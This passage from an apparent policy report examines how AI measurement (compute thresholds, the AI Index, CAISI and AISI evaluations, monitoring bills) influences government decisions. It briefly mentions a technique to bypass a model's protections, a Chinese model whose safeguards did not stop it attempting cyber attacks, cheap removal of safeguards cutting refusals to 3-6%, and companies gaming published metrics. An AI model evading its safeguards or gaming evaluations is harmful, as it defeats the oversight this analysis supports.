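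Wald also said that policymakers spent much of 2023 and 2024 debating whether to set compute thresholds at 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, but that hardly anyone was discussing them by 2026. That may be true in Washington, but in Europe the threshold of 10^25 FLOP is law, so regulators there still need to measure compute.

The transcript attributes to "Meta" a study, almost certainly METR's, of whether AI slows down experienced programmers. Brookings warns that software produced the transcript with minimal review, but someone who quoted only the passage about the study could easily credit the wrong organisation.

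### An annual report when models change monthly

Elham Tabassi, a member of the Index's steering committee who works at Brookings, described the report as a snapshot of the past year in a field that moves very fast. If an edition covers data up to December, appears in April and stays in use until the following April, its figures are between 4 and 16 months old when people read them. That age matters more for some quantities than for others. With training compute growing fivefold a year, a training compute record that old would be too low by a factor of between 1.7 and 8.5. Figures on doctorates are still useful after a year, because the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by only 22% between 2022 and 2024.

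Comparisons between countries' models also go out of date quickly. The 2026 edition reports that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March. By early December that figure was more than eight months old, which is longer than most estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

Continuously updated data avoid this delay but are harder to cite. Epoch's databases change as researchers add models and correct mistakes, so two officials who download them a month apart may get different totals for the same past year. Stanford HAI warns that, for this reason, its yearly counts may not match those in the previous edition. The current version of the report dates its model data to 22 April 2026, a week after the Brookings event, so either the date is wrong or the editors updated the figures after the release.

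Estimates can appear to disagree just because their cut-off dates differ slightly. The 2026 AI Index puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch estimated in May that buyers had acquired about 20 million by the end of 2025. Capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, a rate at which it would rise from the lower figure to the higher one in about seven weeks. The two could be consistent if their cut-off dates differ by that much.

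An annual report suits slow-moving subjects such as patents, laws and public opinion, and gives everyone a fixed text to cite. For chips and model capabilities, officials should use continuously updated data and save a dated copy. Stanford has moved a little towards continuous publication by releasing some new Index findings in November 2026 instead of holding them for the next edition.

### Changing the weights in a country ranking

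Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries. Any overall ranking of this kind combines unlike quantities, so the result depends on how much weight its compilers give each one. According to the 2026 edition, for example, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Singapore produced one, but 61% of people in Singapore had adopted generative AI, compared with 28.3% in the United States.

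To combine these, set the American number of models to 100 and the adoption rate in the United Arab Emirates, 64%, to 100 as well. The United States then scores 100 for models and 44 for adoption, while Singapore scores 2 and 95. The overall score is a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on models | United States | Singapore, total models | Singapore, models per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58 | 72 | 95 |
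| 50% | 72 | 49 | 95 |
| 75% | 86 | 25 | 95 |

With total models, the United States leads as long as models have more than about 34% of the weight. Counted per person, Singapore leads unless models have more than about 91% of the weight, because its one model for 6 million people is nearly the same rate as the United States' 59 for 340 million. If Singapore had released no notable model that year, its score for models would have been zero on either count.

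The total number of models is more relevant to which country could develop a dangerous capability first, while figures per person are more relevant to how well a small country is doing for its size. An overall ranking depends as much on the choice of indicators as on their weights. The United States has 1.7 times as many notable models as China but 23 times as much private investment, while China leads in publications, citations and patents granted. A minister who receives an overall ranking should therefore ask for the separate indicators and check whether a reasonable change in the weights would alter the order.

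## What counts as influence on a government decision

A citation in a government announcement doesn't by itself show that the cited work influenced the decision. Suppose a ministry announces a national data centre and cites Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training compute is growing. The minister may have doubled the budget after seeing that estimate, or an official may have added the citation the night before the announcement, long after the finance ministry had agreed the sum.

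### A ladder of influence

It helps to separate four degrees of influence, from weakest to strongest, because each needs different evidence:

| Degree | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Officials mention a figure | The document itself |
| Consultation | Officials ask the people who produced the figure for advice | A contract, a meeting record or confirmation from the officials |
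| Rule-setting | A law or regulation uses the figure, or a number based on it | Drafts or explanatory papers that trace the number to its source |
| Decision | The figure starts, stops or changes something the government does | Dated records of the plan before and after officials saw the figure, with their reasons |

A citation proves little because officials also cite figures that they did not need. Imagine that outside figures really changed 10% of the decisions in some field. Officials cite the figure in 90% of those cases, and in 60% of the cases where they had already made up their minds. A citation then raises the probability of real influence from 10% to only 14%:

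0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.14

A dated draft showing that the plan changed just after the government received the figure would be far more informative than a citation. If such drafts exist in half of the cases of real influence and in 2% of the others, finding one raises the probability of real influence to 74%. All these percentages are invented, but the draft would be stronger evidence than the citation under any realistic ones.

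It is also possible to overlook real influence. A figure can influence a rule without anyone citing it, and officials who act on a classified test result may never be able to say so.

### Who chose 10^26?

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. It covered companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), these companies had to notify the government before development, report who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and share the results of tests in which people attacked the model. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

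It also required reports on large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives that threshold as 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking. About 50,000 H100s would reach it at their peak 8-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, they would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations, so the two thresholds fit together reasonably well. But the order gives no source for any of its numbers, and it presents them as interim values for the Commerce Department to replace.

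The earliest published proposal for 10^26 seems to be *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper whose lead author was Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anderljung and his co-authors offered the number only as an example and wrote that they had no "definite recommendation". One advantage they saw in a compute threshold was that anyone who can afford that much compute can probably afford to comply with the rules.

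The paper also suggests why the example was so high. According to the paper, no existing general model had sufficiently dangerous abilities, so a threshold meant to catch such abilities had to be above the largest existing models. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about a fifth of 10^26. The paper proposed that a formula could lower the threshold over time to allow for better algorithms, but the order contained none.

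*AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), a DailyAI summary of Politico's reporting, says that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, was closely involved in drafting the order and that the order introduced wide reporting requirements. This is good evidence that RAND was consulted, but it does not show that RAND proposed the 10^26 threshold. RAND and Epoch both received money from Open Philanthropy, but that is not evidence that Epoch's data reached the drafters.

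The threshold had little time to affect anyone before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That April, Kumar and Manning reported only two public models above 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues the order still showed that governments can run compute reporting, but concedes that nobody had tested the reports against a developer trying to mislead the government.

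The number remained in use after the order ended. The Biden administration reused it in its January 2025 export-control framework, and California's SB 53 uses it to define the models it covers. Later rule-makers seem to have copied the number, so its appearance in three sets of rules does not mean that three groups of officials worked it out separately.

### Why Europe chose a lower number

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 and measures compute slightly differently. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that the Act counts all the compute meant to improve a model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The American order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

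The Act does not explain why legislators chose 10^25 or whose data they used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers one rationale, though it is a later interpretation and not a record of what the negotiators thought. A threshold of 10^26 was above the largest models of the time, so it would cover models with new and unpredictable abilities. A threshold of 10^25 would include the leading models, which might already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but might burden developers unnecessarily.

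On that reasoning, choosing a threshold is mostly a policy judgement, but legislators still need to know how large the leading models are. In 2023, anyone who wanted to be sure a threshold covered GPT-4 needed an outside estimate or a leak. Either Epoch's estimate or the leaked chip numbers would have been enough.

Neither the order nor the Act names Epoch AI, although some secondary websites credit it with the legal thresholds. Epoch's impact report lists official uses of its work, and the thresholds are not among them. This is weak evidence against the attribution, because the report covers 2025 and the thresholds date from 2023.

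Epoch quite plausibly had an indirect influence. Anderljung told Epoch that it is among the organisations he cites most often, and CNAS, a Washington think tank, says in a report on AI trends that it relied on Epoch's analysis. Epoch's data probably helped people advising governments see how much training compute the largest models used, which is a much weaker influence than proposing the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

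Similarity between a paper and a law is also weak evidence of influence. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote that the AI Act uses its compute threshold mostly as they had argued it should. But negotiators had agreed on the Act's main terms in December 2023, before the paper came out. The researchers may have influenced the debate earlier, but the similarity does not show that they did.

Clear measurements did become available soon afterwards. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024), Jack Clark of Anthropic converted the thresholds into money. He assumed that an H100 performs 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, at 40% utilisation, and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 then takes about 35 million chip-hours and costs $69 million, or $104 million with half as much again for failures and bugs. A run of 10^25 costs about $10 million. (With 16-bit numbers, which take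 about twice as long, both costs would double.)

Clark predicted that Europe would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. By April 2025, about 30 public models were above the European threshold, according to the estimates that Kumar and Manning used. The number had clearly grown, but without a published forecast from the legislators, nobody can say how far it exceeded their expectations.

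*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that larger initial training runs are the main source of new abilities, and that recent events have undermined this assumption. In 2024, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face made a related point in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, saying that the measure had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, replied that some critics of the threshold wanted to avoid regulation altogether, so a dispute about the number may be about whether to regulate rather than how to measure.

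The European Commission can amend the threshold without a new law. The 2025 study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommended regular reviews, and Epoch advised the Commission's AI Office the same year. Both count as consultation, and neither had led to a new threshold by April 2026.

### CAISI's results and policy on Chinese models

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told CAISI to study leading Chinese models, including how closely they follow Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations as appropriate. It also assigned CAISI work on security weaknesses in foreign AI systems. Because the policy led to these evaluations, their existence is not evidence that measurements influenced the policy.

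CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek appeared that September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said it made clear that American AI was dominant. The Action Plan had already made American dominance a goal, so his statement shows that he found the result useful but doesn't show that it changed his mind.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of the model on 23 July, so the published assessment cannot have prompted the threat, although officials might have seen early results in private.

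There were also reasons to act that had little to do with a cyber test. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) described the problem as one of price, because many companies preferred cheaper Chinese models to stronger American ones.

The assessment can also support opposite arguments. Lutnick could cite it to show that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyber tasks. Someone who wanted tougher restrictions could cite the same page to show that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Both findings are accurate, but neither shows that America leads in AI generally, because the two institutes tested only cyber ability and called their results preliminary.

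They also did not examine how Moonshot had trained the model. On the day the assessment appeared, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official had accused the company of using banned chips and of distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the accusation is true, it supports enforcing chip export controls better, but a score for writing exploits cannot show whether it is true. Showing that estimates of China's compute had changed the controls themselves would require evidence of which estimate officials used and how their plans changed when they received it.

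### The strongest candidate is mostly secret

The clearest case in which a technical finding may have changed a decision involves two American models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both. The department lifted the controls less than three weeks later, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

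An unnamed source at Anthropic told Reuters that the company had added a safeguard against one technique. The company believed the government saw this technique as a way to bypass Fable 5's protections. If so, officials learned of a weakness, restricted the models, and removed the restriction after a fix. That sequence is what one would expect if a test result had driven the decision.

However, the same source said that the vulnerabilities found with the technique were already known and patched. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls mentioned Anthropic's promises to address security risks and work with the government on future models, so the company's cooperation may have mattered as much as the fix. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls. The controls also followed a dispute in which the Pentagon had labelled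 Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was technical without seeing the finding and the government's reasons.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees had begun the investigation in April. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also held closed-door meetings with agencies, companies and researchers, received classified briefings, and used a September advisory from three federal security agencies.

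The companies' answers are the most valuable data in the report, because they describe use that download counts do not measure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built its main model on one from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

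DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving costs for each family. This count doesn't establish heavy dependence, because total spending could have been as low as $125,000, although it could also have been much higher. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

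The report's main figure for the whole market is Chinese models' 41% share of downloads on the leading model-sharing site over the previous year. Earlier in 2026, a Chinese business news site had used the same percentage in a headline announcing that Chinese models had overtaken American ones. It is hard to tell how many people or companies a download share represents.

In their first finding, the committees say that companies across the economy use Chinese models, but concede that much of this use is hard to track because anyone can download the weights without dealing with the developer. They rightly describe the three companies as illustrations rather than a full account, since three chosen companies cannot show how common the practice is. They also cite a Forbes estimate that American firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese developers, which they label as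 reported rather than confirmed.

The committees' chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are less careful about the gap in capability. They write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cyber security. Their evidence is an American developer's report that the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

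But such estimates are so uncertain that five months is hardly different from six. Epoch's October estimate for the same company's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months. The chairmen have a much better argument based on what the model can do. Anyone can download it, and according to the report, removing most of its safeguards costs about $4,400 and cuts its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%. CNAS (2026) had recommended in June that officials look at what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are.

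The report's 12 recommendations include an American programme for open-weight models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components in each product. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically, and to ban them from federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a security specialist at a Washington think tank, who agreed that companies would put low prices ahead of safety.

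Better records of where models come from would fill the gap that the committees identified. Without those records, the case for a ban is harder to assess, because its cost depends on how many systems owners would have to replace. The committees could not count those systems, though they did investigate how dangerous the models are, which affects how much a ban would help. The chairmen's warning is based on the case of Huawei. Congress later paid $5 billion to help remove network equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese supplier. DoorDash's evidence suggests that many AI models would be quicker to replace than equipment on phone masts, though Airbnb's systems might not be.

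The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill in September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The November report may help such bills pass, but it cannot have caused this one, which came first. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees also asked in their investigation whether American companies had an affordable domestic alternative, which shows that they were considering a remedy as well as collecting data.

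### Central banks, energy and national strategies

Epoch's own list of official uses consists mostly of citations. In October 2025, a Federal Reserve note on AI competition in advanced economies mentioned its work. Such notes are staff analysis and do not set interest rates or banking rules. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI*, from April 2025, is closer to policy because governments use the agency's reports to plan, but a citation there does not show that any country built a power line because of Epoch's figures.

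The German case offers slightly stronger evidence of influence. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a think tank, told Epoch that a report on Germany's AI compute strategy relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters and informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Fox describes specifically how the data reached officials, but he is the person who wrote to them, and he does not mention anything they then did differently.

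Payment is better evidence that an official body wanted the information. In 2025, AISI paid Epoch for advice, and Britain's research funding agency ARIA commissioned data from Epoch. Neither contract shows what the client did with the advice or data.

British policy has a closer link to measurement, since AISI is part of the government and its findings can reach ministers without a formal consultation. The British government says companies have used those findings to strengthen their safeguards, but that is influence on companies rather than on a government decision. Showing that AISI had changed a government decision would require records of a minister's plan before a test and a different plan after it. AISI's lack of legal power to demand models suggests that its results had not yet persuaded ministers to make testing compulsory.

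Private users made some of the most specific statements in Epoch's report. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that the company applied the method behind Epoch's capability index to its unreleased models, and that this supported many kinds of decisions. Governments may also use Epoch's figures to make decisions without announcing it.

### Figures without a clear source

Some figures circulate in policy debates without enough information to check them. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that "some estimates" put the share of American AI startups using Chinese open models at around 80%. It did not name the source or say which startups the estimate covered. If the estimate covered only startups that use open models, and those were a quarter of all American AI startups, the true share would be 20%.

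A sourced figure can also seem to support a conclusion while being a poor measure of what the conclusion is about. Luong gave a commission that advises Congress a count of Qwen derivatives. The count may be correct, but it does not measure how much the American economy depends on Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* describes two senior House Republicans urging Trump to support cheaper American models. For that decision, prices and the cost of switching would be more relevant than a count of derivatives.

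### How strong is the record?

| Case | Strongest influence with good public evidence | Evidence that would show more |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 in the American order | Consultation, through RAND | Drafts naming who proposed the number |
| 10^25 in the AI Act | Rule-setting, but from an unknown source | Negotiating papers that explain the choice |
| Federal Reserve and International Energy Agency | Citation | A later decision based on the cited figure |
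| German compute strategy | Consultation, by the think tank's account | Confirmation from a German official |
| CAISI's findings on Chinese models | Citation by politicians | A plan that changed after a result |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Possibly a changed decision | The technical finding and the department's reasons |

The two thresholds show that researchers gave governments a unit for writing rules, but not that a particular dataset determined either number. For most of the other cases, the evidence shows only citation or consultation.

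This record probably misses influence inside governments, especially where test results are classified. It may also make published figures look more influential than they are, because research institutes collect examples of officials using their work, but nobody records the times officials read a figure and ignored it. Without those cases, it is impossible to calculate how often the figures influence decisions. The evidence is good enough to conclude that officials want these measurements and use them in arguments, but it is weak on how often a measurement has changed what a government did.

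## The case for permanent government monitoring

Governments get most of their figures on AI from outside researchers, voluntary agreements with developers and occasional inquiries. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark argued that they should build a permanent capacity of their own. Their argument has four premises:

1. Governments lack detailed and timely information about AI, which makes it harder to govern.
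2. Companies and researchers routinely produce data that could fill the gap.
3. Measurement inside government fits policy better than work bought from outside.
4. Better information leads to better decisions.

They proposed that governments set the objectives and keep the main datasets and search tools, while universities and contractors could do much of the work. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, each for a department with a specific problem.

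### Why not leave it to non-profits?

Epoch AI works on a small budget and publishes its databases for anyone to use. If a ministry can get a good estimate of chip sales for free, paying civil servants to produce another seems wasteful. This objection to the first premise is mostly right for public information, because a second estimate made from the same company accounts and satellite images would share most of the first one's errors.

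Epoch could not find out how Google allocates its chips or how much compute OpenAI used to train its latest model, however much funding it had. Only a government can compel the companies to disclose this information, which no one else has. It therefore makes sense to leave public estimates to outside researchers and have government staff collect what companies keep private.

Private measurement can also stop at any time. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of a contest that Amazon held from 2015 to 2017, in which robots picked items off shelves. They understood that Amazon ended it because progress had disappointed the company. Evidence of slow progress is useful too, but anyone following the contest got no more results. Epoch's reliance on one grant-maker creates a similar risk. Government programmes are not always permanent either. President Biden's reporting rules for large training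 runs lasted less than fifteen months.

### Scarcer data and gamed metrics

The second premise was easier to defend in 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to read research papers to find out how much compute a system had used. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out that leading developers used to publish such details with their large models, but that this information was becoming scarcer.

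The data that companies still publish may not answer policymakers' questions. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the European Commission's research service made its own attempt to monitor AI and found that benchmark and competition scores did not adequately show policymakers what AI systems could do.

Metrics also become less reliable when companies benefit from a good score. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to publish rankings, for example of the fairest systems, so that companies would compete for first place. A company could then compete by making its system fairer, or by raising only its score on the published test.

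Their paper also describes a partial remedy, which is to track a familiar test alongside harder variants of it. Researchers have made versions of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, that contain unusually confusing pictures, or cartoons and sculptures of the same objects. If a system's score rises from 80% to 95% on the ordinary photographs but only from 40% to 41% on the difficult ones, most of the improvement is probably specific to the familiar test. Governments can also limit gaming by using some measures only for early warning, with no reward or penalty attached.

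### Politics and dependence

Whittlestone and Clark give three reasons for governments to do their own measurement. Officials can choose what to measure, the public sector gains people who understand the technology, and later projects can reuse the same tools. Their best example is face recognition. The Gender Shades audit of 2018 built on a dataset and methods that the standards agency NIST had developed. The following year NIST went well beyond that audit, testing more than a hundred systems and publishing 1,200 pages of technical analysis.

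Governments would also have few companies to monitor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch.

Politicians can interfere with official measurement, as the White House did when it told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Statistical offices reduce this risk by fixing publication dates in advance and giving their staff legal protection. CAISI has less protection because a commerce secretary created it. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would establish it in law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). That would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a commerce secretary could still withhold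 an embarrassing result unless the law also required publication.

Government monitors also depend on AI companies for access to models and compete with them for staff. A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. Legal rights of access would help with the first problem, and better pay would help with the second.

Hiring private auditors does not remove the dependence. Under the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI in the House of Representatives, the largest developers would each hire an "independent verification organisation" to assess their handling of catastrophic risk, so the auditor would work for the company it was judging. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists several safeguards: the government would license the auditors, the law would forbid them to misrepresent their findings, and Congress's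 audit office would report every year on their independence from the industry. These safeguards seem worthwhile, but they would require the government to have enough expertise to check the auditors' work.

### When does information improve a decision?

The fourth premise holds only if someone can act differently after seeing the information. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, and delaying a release to make the model safe would cost $300 million. Suppose also that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

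| What the government can do | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with or without the test | $500 million |
| Delay every model, without the test | $300 million |
| Delay only the models that the test flags | about $140 million |

Of the $140 million, about $40 million comes from delaying the 13.5% of models that the test flags, and $100 million comes from the 1% of models that are dangerous but pass. The test is worth about $160 million per model if the government can delay a release. Without that power, the test has value only if the developer chooses to act on the result or the public uses the warning to prepare.

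Whittlestone and Clark recognised a related danger, that a government might create a measurement body with no link to decision-makers. Their pilots for particular departments were meant to prevent this. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the FRONTIER Act has the same problem because the government would see a great deal but could act only on very large events. Under the July version of the act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model only after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage.

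Governments can also have power without a clear process for using information. The June executive order created no mandatory licence, but less than two weeks later the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress calls this sequence part of a "de facto licensing regime". In August, five senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Their letter asked which agencies evaluated the risk of models, naming seven candidates that included CAISI and the National Security Agency, and what legal authority the administration intended to use (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A permanent body with a defined role would at least have made it easier to tell which agencies were responsible for evaluation.

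### How the 2021 predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments ignored their proposal. Governments adopted part of the proposal by setting up testing bodies in 2023, so later events are not a clean test of the predictions.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that new systems would take policymakers by surprise and lead to hurried, uninformed laws. The first part of that prediction has held up well. After ChatGPT appeared, Mulani and Whittlestone described policymaking as "hasty and panicked", although Whittlestone was in effect assessing her own prediction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* separately describes how the European Union "scrambled" to adapt its AI Act to generative models.

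The US government was surprised again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unprecedented cyber abilities. The Trump administration had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months, then sharply changed its position, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). CAISI was already testing leading models, so having a testing body was not enough to prevent the surprise. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI missed the warning signs or senior officials ignored them.

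The prediction that laws would be hurried fits the executive branch better than Congress. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to formal bill in only seven weeks, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that private companies would probably fund measurement schemes that served their commercial interests. This was only partly right. Companies have paid for individual benchmarks, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, but most of Epoch's donations come from a philanthropic grant-maker. Companies have also lobbied over regulation, which the prediction did not cover. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (October 2026), Hashim criticised a draft law that Clark's own company had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could make a dangerous release even harder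 to stop.

The remaining prediction was that companies would exploit poor monitoring to deploy harmful systems, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. Companies have deployed systems that caused harm, but nobody can say how many they would have held back under better monitoring, so this prediction is too vague to score.

### What each design could see and compel

Later designs give governments much more than the customer's view that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. The table compares their proposal with two from Britain and two sets of rules that became official policy:

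| Design | What the government would learn | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | Published research and the behaviour of products on sale | Nothing new |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | The start of large training runs, trends in compute use, records of harm | Nothing at first, but disclosure if Parliament legislated |
| Mulani and Whittlestone | Compute and test results, starting before training | Nothing |
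| EU AI Act | Which models exceed 10^25 FLOP, and answers to its questions | Notification, information and risk management, backed by fines |
| American order, 2023 to January 2025 | Training runs above 10^26 operations, safety tests, protection of weights, large clusters | Reports only |

The Ada Lovelace Institute offered the British government several options, some of which needed no new law. Ministers could immediately ask developers to report large training runs, and could set up a public record of harm from AI. In the longer term, they could require companies to disclose their compute in a standard form. The institute also suggested a central body to monitor the developers of general-purpose models. Without one, the regulators for medicine, finance and employment might each assess the same model and send its developer overlapping or conflicting demands.

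Mulani and Whittlestone set out one option in detail for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Developers would send a small government team a "training run report" before and during training, and again before and after release. The first version would ideally arrive at least a month before training began. It would cover the planned compute, the number and type of chips, how they were connected, where they were and who provided them. Later versions would add the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

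The team would have a policy manager and two technical experts. Three developers had just promised the British government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought access could not replace the reports. The reports would include tests that officials could not yet run themselves and facts that nobody can learn by using a model, and they would arrive before training was finished.

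Mulani and Whittlestone saw two main risks. Competitors or criminals might obtain the reports, so only a few trusted staff should see the full versions. Developers might also stop looking for dangers if finding one could get them into trouble. They suggested promising limits on how officials could use the information, and perhaps some protection from legal liability. But these promises could also protect a company that found a serious danger and did nothing about it. Requiring every developer to run certain tests, or having the government run them, would remove the advantage of not looking for dangers.

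One reason to prefer a voluntary scheme is that compulsory or repeated requests might produce fewer and worse answers. That is reasonable for a pilot with cooperative companies, but a permanent system also has to work for developers that would rather say nothing. Governments would learn the least about those developers from a voluntary scheme.

### The proposals of December 2026

By early December 2026, three substantial bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports.

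| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR | Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block them |

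SAFE comes closest to what Whittlestone and Clark wanted, since government staff would do the testing, but it goes far beyond their proposal. Under it, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limiting capability growth would require a trustworthy way to measure it, and it is hard to tell from the existing indices even whether progress has accelerated.

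In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. The White House has moved in a similar direction without a new law. Its SI Force, a group working on advanced AI, gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says developers should show "they've done their homework" before wide use. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force. If the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would increase 32-fold in that time. By then, open-weight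 models, which trail the best closed ones by months, would probably have surpassed the models that prompted the bill.

Any of these systems would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology says of another plan that relied on CAISI that its checks would be only as strong as the agency's capacity. Suppose five developers each produce six important models a year, and each evaluation takes five people four weeks. That is 600 person-weeks, or about 13 full-time testers. If testing internal versions as well tripled the number of models, the agency would need about 39. Neither number is large for a government, but people with these skills are scarce and expensive. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for containing little detail on how to set up the office that would run the system.

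CNAS, a Washington think tank, has proposed that officials assess major new models within 72 hours of release. That is enough time to run standard tests and warn defenders about obvious dangers, but not to carefully refine the tools and instructions given to a model, which in AISI's experience can raise its scores. A 72-hour assessment should therefore be a first estimate, followed by a fuller one.

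In Britain, a House of Commons committee has called for an AI bill, but AISI still has no legal right to see a model. International proposals are further from giving anyone access. A UN scientific panel assesses existing AI research but does not inspect companies. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. A shared framework could spare developers from sending different reports to every government, but countries would first have to agree on who may see the results.

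### A strong model that never leaves its developer

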